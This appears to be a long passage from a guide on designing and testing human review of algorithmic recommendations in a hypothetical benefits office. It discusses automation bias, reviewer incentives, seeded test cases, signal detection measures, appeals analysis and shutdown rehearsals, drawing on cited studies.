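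*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes another irony of using AI to catch hazards. A system set to one task can fail to report hazards outside that task, and a person who trusts the system is poorly placed to notice the omission. For example, a benefits system that checks incomes might not flag a hospital letter in the same file.

Attention also fades over time. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

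People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. One likely reason is that people who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

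Under the benefits office's original arrangement, each reviewer handles 100 cases a day and sees five wrong recommendations. If the system's error rate fell to 0.5 per cent, each reviewer would see one wrong recommendation every two days, or about every 12 hours of checking, and would be right 99.5 per cent of the time even if they approved every recommendation without reading it.

People who miss an error may not realize it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They were often highly confident after missing one, and seeing the results of earlier rounds did not correct their confidence. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but if the effect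 is real, an office whose errors are 200 cases apart can expect almost no benefit from the added care.

This is another reason to send uncertain cases to people. The office's 200 least certain cases contain 35 errors, so reviewers who open only those find an error in about one file in six, compared with one in twenty when they open everything.

### What careful checking costs

Even an alert reviewer may have little to gain from checking the algorithm's output. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version.

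In its simplest form, the reviewer either checks a case or approves it unread. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *q* the chance that a reviewer who checks will correct an error, *c* the cost of checking in effort, and *R* the payment for each correct decision. Assume that checking never spoils a correct recommendation. A reviewer who approves unread is right with probability 1 − *p* and expects to earn (1 − *p*)*R*. One who checks is right with probability 1 − *p* + *pq* and expects (1 − *p* + *pq*)*R* − *c*. Checking is worth the effort only if

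*pqR* > *c*, or *R* > *c* / (*pq*).

When errors become ten times rarer, the payment has to become ten times larger. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a case costs a reviewer the equivalent of €1 in effort and catches 60 per cent of errors:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong recommendations each reviewer meets | Payment needed for each correct decision | Reviewer's pay for 100 cases |
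|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 5 a day | €33 | About €3,300 |
| 1 per cent | 1 a day | €167 | About €16,600 |
| 0.5 per cent | 1 every two days | €333 | About €33,300 |

No office would pay reviewers this much. Yin and colleagues show that as long as pay depends only on accuracy, more complex schemes, such as a bonus for a high overall score or for agreeing with other reviewers, may slow the rise in the necessary pay, but it still rises without limit as errors disappear.

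The model is a simplification in which reviewers care only about money and effort, whereas many real reviewers would check because a family's income is at stake. It also rules out negative pay. A €333 fine for each wrong decision would create the same incentive far more cheaply, but it would punish reviewers for errors they had no means of catching.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists some responses a rational manager might choose: delaying the better system, using it without review and accepting its occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes economist Susan Athey's similar thinking about AI that errs often enough to keep people making an effort.

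A deliberately worse system would leave the benefits office much worse off. A system with a 0.5 per cent error rate makes five mistakes a day with nobody checking it, while the office's present system leaves 39 after a good review. Preferring the weaker system could make sense only if the two were much closer in accuracy, or if the better one's rare errors did far more harm. The Wharton article also makes a more useful suggestion, which is to choose AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

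Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to stay attentive by placing *seeded cases*, test cases with known answers, among the real ones. The system deliberately gives a wrong recommendation in each seeded case, and the reviewer earns a bonus for correcting it. If 2 of each reviewer's 100 daily cases are seeded, a bonus of about €83 per correction makes checking worthwhile. Each reviewer then earns about €100 a day in bonuses, whether the system's real error rate is 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent. At the lower rate, reviewers also see about five times as many wrong recommendations as they would without seeded cases.

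Reviewers must not be able to tell seeded cases from real ones, so the system's own past mistakes make better material than invented ones. The bonus has another weakness in yes-or-no decisions, because a reviewer could collect every bonus by overturning every recommendation without reading the case. To prevent this, the office would have to deduct something for each correct recommendation overturned. Seeded cases can also measure how often reviewers catch errors, which may be useful even if the office pays no bonus.

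### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An office can protect reviewers' independence by hiding the recommendation until they have recorded their own answer. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then change their answers. Another saw the recommendation from the start, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations contained a plausible error.

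| Result | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer when the recommendation was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied a wrong recommendation completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer when the recommendation was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's recommendation was wrong, trainees who saw it before making their own judgment did worse than trainees without AI, while those who made their own judgment first did about as well as trainees without AI.

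The one-point difference in the bottom row could easily be chance, but Yan's trial was not designed to show that judging first does no harm when the advice is good. This matters in an office where 95 per cent of recommendations are right, because a loss too small for the trial to detect could cancel the gain. If the benefits office's reviewers responded as the trainees did, judging first would lead them to correct about 8 more of the 50 wrong recommendations and wrongly overturn 9 or 10 more of the 950 correct ones.

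Professionals who judged first also became more independent of the AI, but not clearly more accurate. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis afterwards. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its output from the start did marginally better. When they disagreed with the AI, radiologists who had judged first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. However, judging first took no extra time, which removes the most common practical objection to it.

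Bad advice can still mislead people after they have recorded their own answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted medical images and then saw an AI's output. Wrong output lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

The benefits office should therefore hide the recommendation where reviewers know something the system does not, as with disputed absences. The system probably does better than the staff on simple income checks, so hiding the recommendation there could easily add errors.

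### Questions, explanations and warnings

Judging first is one example of a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Others show the AI's advice only on request, or only after a wait. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such features reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. However, people liked them less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. In an experiment cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations.

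The effect of interrupting reviewers also depends on the question they are asked. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, but it was less effective, and combining the two may have been worse than asking about assumptions alone. In the benefits office, "Where did this income figure come from?" is therefore more promising than "Are you sure?", and the office should not choose questions based on reviewers' preferences.

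A pause that serves no clear purpose may only slow people down. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forcing people to consider the AI's advice closely when their trust was high improved their decisions. When trust was low, a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not make them more willing to use good advice. A ten-second delay on each of the office's 1,000 cases would take nearly three hours of staff time a day.

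Explanations help when they make checking easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* reports this pattern across five studies with 731 participants. Many explanations do not make checking easier. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became less accurate, by 11.3 percentage points, when they used a systematically biased AI. Explanations that highlighted parts of the image made no significant difference to this loss. A paragraph explaining why a claimant's income exceeds the limit probably wouldn't help either, because the reviewer would still have to open the file to check it. Showing the employer's return and the payslip side by side would let the reviewer spot a mismatch in seconds.

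Evidence on displaying the system's uncertainty is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance, lists it among the interventions with no effect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the wording mattered. Displaying uncertainty doesn't help when an employer has reported the wrong income, because the system's confidence is high in those cases too.

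General warnings about accuracy seem to help with only some errors. In a simulated cockpit, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A specific warning might do better. If the auditor discovers that one payroll company has been sending bad figures, naming the company gives reviewers something to look for.

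### Time, batches and second readers

None of these measures can work if reviewers don't open the file. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. It flagged claims in which the diagnosis did not match any that Cigna accepted for the treatment, and company doctors could then reject them in batches. According to the report, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one person could finish the benefits office's 1,000 cases in 20 minutes.

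Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures, does not use AI, and denies nobody care because it runs after treatment. This last point is fair as far as medical harm is concerned, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. Cigna's response also does not explain how a doctor could assess a claim in about a second.

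Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found that people given longer for each decision were less anchored to an AI's prediction. When they gave people extra time on the cases where the AI was least confident, and told them why, decisions improved where the AI's prediction was both low-confidence and wrong. The benefits office can do the same by setting workloads that leave reviewers enough time for hard cases. A minimum time on screen would be easier to enforce, but reviewers could easily fake it.

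The evidence for smaller batches is weaker than the laboratory work on vigilance suggests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial in English breast screening that covered about 1.2 million women. Two people read each batch of mammograms, and in half of the batches the second reader worked in reverse order so that the two would not be tired at the same point. Reversing the order did not change the number of cancers found, and detection did not decline as readers worked through a batch. The readers were trained specialists doing a familiar job, which may explain why they did not show the decline Mackworth found.

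Job rotation has similarly uncertain benefits. EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, but Buser and colleagues (2020) found that professional screeners' detection stayed stable over an hour. The benefits office might still move reviewers between income checks, disputed absences and telephone calls to make the job less monotonous, but it shouldn't count on catching many more errors.

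A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers work separately. In Skitka and colleagues' simulator, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions and to miss problems the system had not flagged. By contrast, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the interventions with positive results.

The office must also decide what happens when two reviewers disagree. Suppose each catches 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and overturns 2 per cent of correct ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. A single reviewer leaves 39 wrong decisions each day. If either of two reviewers can overturn a recommendation alone, they catch 84 per cent of the errors but nearly double the false overrides, leaving about 46 wrong decisions. If both must agree, they catch only 36 per cent of the errors but make almost no false overrides, leaving about 32. Adding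 a second reviewer doubles the staff time in both cases, and whether it improves the results depends on a rule that an office might set without much thought.

### Buttons and written reasons

Small differences in effort can steer reviewers towards one answer. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend action in immigration cases. In 2024 The Guardian reported, from documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but did not have to give a reason for accepting one. Privacy International feared that officials would rubber-stamp the tool's output.

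The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool that helps staff prioritise their work, and said that caseworkers consider every recommendation on its individual merits. Even if they do, they can still find that one answer takes more effort to give than the other.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models this choice. A person who trusts the AI weighs the likely gain from deciding independently against the effort it takes. If the effort is large enough, it is rational to accept the recommendation even when the person is more likely than the AI to be right. Requiring people to explain rejections adds effort only when they reject the recommendation. In the benefits office, a two-minute explanation would increase the average time for a case by more than half.

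Requiring reviewers to explain their overrides can be reasonable, because the office learns why they disagree with the system and the requirement might discourage careless overrides. If it deterred one override in five, good and bad alike, the office's daily errors would rise from 39 to about 41, but errors would fall if it deterred mainly careless overrides. An immigration office has less reason to take that risk when a wrong recommendation could lead to someone's removal from the country.

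The office could avoid the imbalance by asking every reviewer to select the document that decided the case, whether they accept or reject the recommendation. This takes a few seconds either way and requires the reviewer to look for a document.

### What makes the work tolerable

Reviewers who check files carefully for an afternoon may not keep it up for a year. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each.

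Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. The work became more satisfying when they looked for particular problems, such as students whom the AI had wrongly failed. The researchers concluded from the discussions that participants needed to understand their role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful and have contact with others. They combined these needs with existing research on good work to produce twelve considerations for designers, grouped by whether work is stimulating, builds mastery, allows autonomy, connects people and makes tolerable demands.

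The participants also designed their own interfaces on paper. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, so that overseers would not go back to marking everything. Leaving it out could suit someone who samples automatic renewals, but not a reviewer who must approve each stopped payment. Some participants wanted the AI to behave like a friendly colleague, but Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias. The workshops did not test whether any of these designs help people catch errors.

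*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) reports on three months of real oversight, in which eight university tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but called the task boring, tedious and "like a chore". Above all, they could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

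In week 9, the researchers added several features and revised the assistant's instructions using the tutors' comments. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery, and the other reported no change. But the researchers had revised the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. The study covered only eight people and about three weeks of the new interface, so it can show what bothered these tutors but not how common the problem is. It also did not measure whether they caught more errors.

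Some of the tutors' difficulties came from the lack of an agreed standard. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same behaviour to be a problem in one conversation and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show overseers where they disagree, but someone in charge has to decide what counts as right. In the benefits office, the director would have to say what makes a good reason for missing an interview.

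The benefits office would need to restrict the filter. Some workshop participants chose the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check, and reviewers who could choose their own cases might leave the difficult claimants waiting. The office could let reviewers choose the order of their day's cases but require them to finish all of them. Provided somebody acts on the faults they report, it could also send each reviewer a weekly note about what happened as a result, for example that the supplier had corrected the way the system reads sick notes.

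## Testing whether the oversight works

A benefits office can give its reviewers authority, time and a well-designed screen and still not know whether they catch errors. The override rate, which the office will probably check first because its software already records it, does not show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 39, a rate of 3.9 per cent. The office would be left with 11 errors if all 39 overrides were corrections, but 49 if reviewers corrected 20 wrong recommendations and overturned 19 correct ones.

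Overrides may help an institution meet Colorado's burden of proof, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean the oversight is good. A correction rate of zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, points out that someone who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate is not reviewing it.

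The office can learn much more from the same log by checking which overrides were right. Review changes a decision only when a reviewer overrides the system, so it reduces total errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Here 20 of 39 are, so review reduces the total by one error. If the office considers one wrong stop as bad as five wrong renewals, overturning recommended stops is worthwhile if more than one in six of those overrides is right, but overturning recommended renewals is worthwhile only if more than five in six are.

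This check doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed, because those are among the 961 recommendations they accepted.

### Sensitivity and readiness to override

A reviewer may override more recommendations because they have become better at spotting errors or because they have become more suspicious. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using *signal detection theory* to separate the two. The theory distinguishes *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, from *response bias*, which is how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive.

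The theory treats each case as giving the reviewer some level of suspicion. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer overrides whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors and also overturns more correct recommendations. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two kinds:

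*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-override rate).

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Reviewers who catch 40 per cent of errors and override 2 per cent of correct recommendations have a *d*′ of −0.25 − (−2.05), or 1.8.

Suppose a manager worried about rubber-stamping tells these reviewers to be more suspicious, and their catch rate rises to 60 per cent. If their sensitivity has not changed, their false-override rate also rises, to about 6 per cent. Suppose instead that the office adds payslips to the files, and the catch rate rises to 60 per cent with no increase in false overrides.

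| Reviewers | *d*′ | Catch rate | False-override rate | Overrides a day | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 1.8 | 40% | 2% | 39 | 49 |
| More suspicious | 1.8 | 60% | 6.1% | 88 | 78 |
| Less suspicious | 1.8 | 23% | 0.6% | 17 | 44 |
| Better informed | 2.3 | 60% | 2% | 49 | 39 |

An office that measured only the catch rate would think the manager's instruction had worked as well as the payslips had. With a *d*′ of 1.8, the reviewers would make the fewest total errors by overriding only about 17 recommendations a day. They should still be more willing to overturn a recommended stop than a recommended renewal, because a wrong stop does more harm. The calculation assumes two bell curves of equal width, so it is better for diagnosing a problem than for predicting exact totals.

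If sensitivity is low, the office has to find out whether reviewers lack the information they need, fail to notice it, or misinterpret it, a distinction Gaube and colleagues make. Instructions and incentives are more likely to change response bias than to improve sensitivity.

### Establishing the correct answers

The office should write down what it will test before it collects any data. The ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK data protection regulator, calls for a test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure, or at least to state as an assumption.

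The office then needs correct answers to compare with its reviewers' decisions. For some cases, it can wait for a later outcome, such as a tax record that confirms what a claimant earned. For others, it needs an independent panel whose members decide each case separately, without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. The panel should examine accepted recommendations as well as overrides. It also needs enough time to investigate, because if it reads the same incomplete file in the same 3.6 minutes, it will repeat the reviewers' mistakes and record them as correct answers.

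An internal panel can also produce a flattering figure. For nearly 15 years, attorneys at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals checked a random 5 to 10 per cent of judges' draft decisions on veterans' benefits and sent the judge a memo if they found a legal error. According to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, the Board decided 62 per cent more cases in 2018 than in 2017 and reported 94 per cent accuracy.

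Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) examined the programme in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, using data on nearly 600,000 cases. According to Medical Xpress (2019), they concluded that the 94 per cent figure was wrong. Ames, a co-author who had led the review team, called it "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that the Board itself defines the types of error it looks for and has not fully assessed what causes the common ones. The benefits office should therefore have someone outside the review team define what counts as an error, and nobody on the panel should report to a manager whose bonus depends on the result.

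### Inserting seeded cases

Panels are an expensive way to measure a catch rate because most cases contain no error to catch. The number of errors needed for an estimate is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *e*²,

where *c* is the expected catch rate, *e* is the acceptable margin on either side, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. To estimate a catch rate of 40 per cent to within 10 points, the office needs 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92 errors. Since one recommendation in twenty is wrong, a panel would have to examine about 1,840 ordinary cases to find that many. At 18 minutes each, this would take 552 hours.

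Seeded cases provide the sample much faster. If each of the ten reviewers receives two wrong recommendations a day with known answers, the office has its 92 wrong recommendations in a week. Even then, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent. With a false-override rate of 2 per cent, reviewers correct as many errors as they introduce at a catch rate of 38 per cent, so the office would still not know whether review reduces errors. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 percentage points either way would take about 2,300 seeded cases, or more than five months. A week's test can show whether review is very good or very bad, but if it is borderline, the panel's check of overrides is a better use of time.

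Airports have used seeded cases for years. *Threat image projection* adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives to the images of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags, and records whether the security officer notices them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years.

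Officers who found more of the projected items were also more likely to find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But officers found a smaller share of the real items, 79 per cent on average, so an officer who finds 90 per cent of projected items would not necessarily find 90 per cent of real threats.

Part of the difference may come from unrealistic images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), professional officers judged that 34 per cent of the images contained visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent when the system projected the item onto loose belongings in a tray and 8 per cent when it projected the item onto a bag. A benefits office could make the same mistake by inserting an obvious payroll error into a tidy file. It can avoid this by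 using its own past errors, but somebody has already discovered those, and reviewers will probably do worse on the kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

The office needs far more data to judge an individual reviewer. Buser and colleagues found that when an airport's average score was below 90 per cent, about 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers. That is enough to compare groups. For results with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. At two seeded cases a day, a benefits reviewer would need about five months to reach that number, so a bad score over one week mostly reflects chance and is a poor basis for discipline.

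Buser and colleagues also had no usable data on false alarms. Without such data, nobody can tell whether an officer who catches errors is perceptive or merely suspicious. The office should therefore combine its seeded errors with the panel's check of overrides, which shows how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations.

### Keeping test cases away from real people

When an airport officer spots a projected weapon, the system reveals that it was a test, and the officer must inspect the bag again without the image. Otherwise a real weapon in the same bag could get through. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give human reviewers deliberately misleading information, and these need similar protection. In a benefits office, a badly managed test could stop someone's income. The office should follow these rules:

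- Build each seeded case from a closed file and change the identifying details, so that no live claim depends on the answer.
- Give the case a reference number that the payment and letter systems reject, whatever the reviewer decides.
- Send any telephone call about the case to a colleague who plays the claimant.
- Have someone outside the review team keep the list of seeded cases and confirm each evening that all of them have left the queue.
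- Keep the cases out of official statistics and out of any data used to train the system.
- Add staff time for the tests. At 3.6 minutes each, 20 seeded cases take 72 minutes a day, which should not come from real claimants' time.

Reviewers should know that testing takes place, as the airport officers did. The office should not plant a wrong recommendation in a live claim, even if it plans to reverse the result the same evening, because one missed reversal could leave a family without money.

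### Comparing reviewed and unreviewed cases

Seeded cases show whether reviewers notice errors, but not whether review makes claimants better off. To find out, the office can randomly assign some cases to review, let the system's recommendation stand in others, and compare errors, complaints, delays and hardship in the two groups. Random assignment matters because if reviewers chose their own cases, those cases would differ from the rest, as probably happened with Michigan's fraud accusations.

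The comparison requires large groups if it covers every kind of case. If review lowers the error rate from 5 to 3.9 per cent, the experiment would need about 5,500 cases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, and the panel would have to establish the right answer in all 11,000. Among the least certain cases, 17.5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and 18-minute reviews would lower this to about 7 per cent. About 150 cases in each group would be enough to detect that reduction. An office should therefore start its experiment with the cases where it expects review to lower the error rate most.

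A benefits agency should not withhold human review from claimants who are about to lose their payments, and the law may forbid it. It could instead skip review only for some of the cases where the algorithm recommends renewal, since a mistake there costs the public money but leaves nobody without an income. Where the algorithm recommends stopping payments, the agency could review every case but randomise the kind of review, for example by hiding the recommendation from half of the reviewers. It would need about 95 wrong recommendations under each kind of review to distinguish a catch rate of 60 per cent from one of 40 per cent.

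### Analysing appeals

The number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not appeal because they don't know the procedure or fear that appealing will count against them. A fall in appeals could mean that decisions have improved or that the appeal form has become harder to find.

The office can distinguish these by checking stops that nobody appealed. If the system decided all 100 daily stops alone, it would make 2,000 stops in a month of 20 working days, and 200 of them would be wrong. Suppose 200 claimants appeal and 100 of them win. If a panel examines a random 200 of the 1,800 stops without an appeal, it should find about 11 wrong ones, which implies about 100 among all 1,800. The office would then know that appeals were correcting only half of its wrong stops. If it also recorded claimants'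 language, disability and age, it could see which groups were underrepresented in the appeals.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

Sterz and colleagues count stop buttons that do not work as "pseudo-options". Pressing a button is the only sure way to find out whether it works. The office should do this first on a copy of the system, then on the live system at a quiet time, with the duty manager who would have to decide in an emergency.

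The rehearsal should measure the time from the first warning until all automatic decisions have stopped. It should also check whether queued decisions still take effect and whether payments continue as planned. The EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system can halt "in a safe state", but participants in Langer and colleagues' seminar had difficulty defining one for systems that do not operate in real time. In the benefits office, a safe state would mean that nobody loses money because of the halt.

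The ICO recommends having a fallback option and agreeing how long it can be used while developers fix the fault. At 18 minutes per case, the office's ten reviewers could decide 200 claims a day by hand. A five-day shutdown would therefore leave a backlog of 4,000 claims. If the system stayed off, extending payments for a month would give the office time to clear only some of them. A rehearsal might also show that newer staff have never decided a claim without a recommendation.

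### When there is no agreed answer

All these tests except the rehearsal depend on knowing which decisions are right. For a disputed absence from an interview, there may be no fact that settles whether the claimant's excuse was good enough. The office can still have three panel members judge the same 100 files separately. If they all agree on 70, it can use those to measure reviewers' errors. Calling one answer "correct" in the other 30 would be false precision, so for those the office should check whether the reviewer obtained the claimant's account, applied the published criteria and gave a relevant reason. It can also send disguised copies of a file to several reviewers to see how often they disagree.

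Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, because its three members can share a prejudice. Langer, Baum and Schlicker show that signal detection theory can also apply to unfairness, but only after someone chooses a standard of fairness. Suppose a larger share of one group of claimants have incomes that have risen above the limit. A reviewer who checks whether payments are stopped at equal rates across groups would report a problem, while one who checks whether they are *wrongly* stopped at equal rates might not. The office can't measure how well its overseers detect unfairness until it tells them which standard to use.

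### When only some outcomes are visible

The right answer in a bail decision is often unknown, because a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 100 people, and judges release 40 of them, of whom 10 are arrested again. If none of the 60 detained would have been arrested, the rearrest rate for the whole group is 10 per cent. If all 60 would have been, it is 70 per cent. The 25 per cent rate among those released does not narrow this range, because judges probably released the people who seemed safest.

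Reporting the whole range is honest, but the range is often too wide to be useful. Analysts can narrow it by comparing strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did. They can also avoid the problem by running a randomised trial like the one in Dane County, which compares two arrangements without measuring the error rate of either. Employers face a similar problem because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

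The benefits office is in a better position because it can investigate a random sample of renewals without endangering anybody. It should do so before concluding from a lack of complaints that reviewers are better at judging renewals.

### Measuring reasons, hearings and accountability

A person who explains decisions well but has no power to change them would fail an accuracy test. If the office employs people for purposes other than improving accuracy, it needs measures suited to those purposes.

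| Purpose | What to test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Giving true reasons | Change the fact cited in the letter on a copy of the file and run the decision again | The decision stays the same |
| Letting claimants contest decisions | Ask volunteers to read the letter, say what evidence would help, and file a mock appeal | They cannot identify the evidence or complete the form |
| Giving claimants a hearing | Check whether the official recorded the claimant's account before deciding, and whether relevant new facts ever change the result | Calls take place only after the decision, or never affect it |
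| Accountability | Trace a sample of decisions back to the named official | The official lacked the power, time or evidence to decide differently |

The test of reasons works best on the system itself. If a letter gives a missed interview as the reason a payment stopped, the office can remove the missed interview from a copy of the file and rerun the system. If the system still recommends stopping the payment, the letter may have given the wrong reason. But if the claimant was also over the income limit, either fact would have been enough to stop the payment, and removing only one would change nothing. The office should therefore remove the facts separately and then together. To test human reviewers, the office has to give versions of the file with and without the fact to different people at random, because anyone who had already seen the case would remember it.

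To assess contestability, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends testing whether the appeals process is accessible and tracking processing times, the share of appeals that lead to a correction, and whether the same problem recurs, rather than just counting appeals. It also recommends checking that a different person actually re-examines the case. An appeals officer who reads only the first reviewer's summary would meet the formal requirement without giving the claimant a fresh decision.

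### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Most organisations will find it easier to fill in a checklist than to test their oversight empirically. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe possible checklist items for the EU AI Act, such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one even if its oversight does not work. Empirical tests provide evidence of whether the oversight works, but they require expertise, and their results may not apply to another workplace or a later version of the system. Small organisations may not be able to afford them.

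The paper suggests combining checklists and empirical tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss an office that ticks every box but catches no errors. It would be better to use the checklist for things an inspector can look up, such as training records, and to require at least a small test of anything that depends on what people do. Many offices could run a week of seeded cases and have a panel check 100 overrides.

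Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that, in hindsight, an organisation could justify any approach as the "best possible" one. The director should therefore set the thresholds before anyone sees the results. Evidence alone cannot determine them, because how much oversight is sufficient is partly a moral question. For the benefits office, they might look like this:

| Test | Result that requires action | Action |
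|---|---|---|
| Panel check of overrides | No more than one in six overturned stops, or five in six overturned renewals, was right | Redesign review for that type of case, or end it if the law allows |
| Seeded wrong stops | Reviewers catch fewer than 60 per cent | Change the time, files or training within a month, then test again |
| Check of reasons | More than 5 in 100 letters give a reason that made no difference | Hold new stops until staff correct the letters |
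| Shutdown rehearsal | Automatic decisions continue an hour after the halt, or anyone loses a payment because of it | Suspend automatic decisions until a rehearsal succeeds |
| System and reviewers together | At least 80 errors a day, the number staff make alone | Withdraw the system |

The office must also decide what to do when a result is inconclusive. With about 92 seeded stops, it can be confident that the true catch rate exceeds 60 per cent only if reviewers catch about 70 per cent of them. Where a mistake could cause a family to lose its home, the office should count an inconclusive result against the arrangement, which is also Green's recommended default.

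If a redesigned role fails again, the office has to remove either the review or the system. It can end the review if the system does better without it, the law permits this, and the reviewers serve no other purpose. But if the office justified using the system for stops by promising that a person would catch its mistakes, and its reviewers cannot, it should stop using the system for those decisions. Its ten reviewers could decide all 100 stops by hand at 36 minutes per stop, but they would have no time left for the renewals.

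## How oversight roles change purpose over time

Tests show how an oversight role works at the time they are run. A year later, the reviewers may have three times as many cases, a new version of the system and a manager who uses their signatures for another purpose, while their job description has not changed. *Role drift* is a change in an oversight role's work or purpose that nobody has formally decided on.

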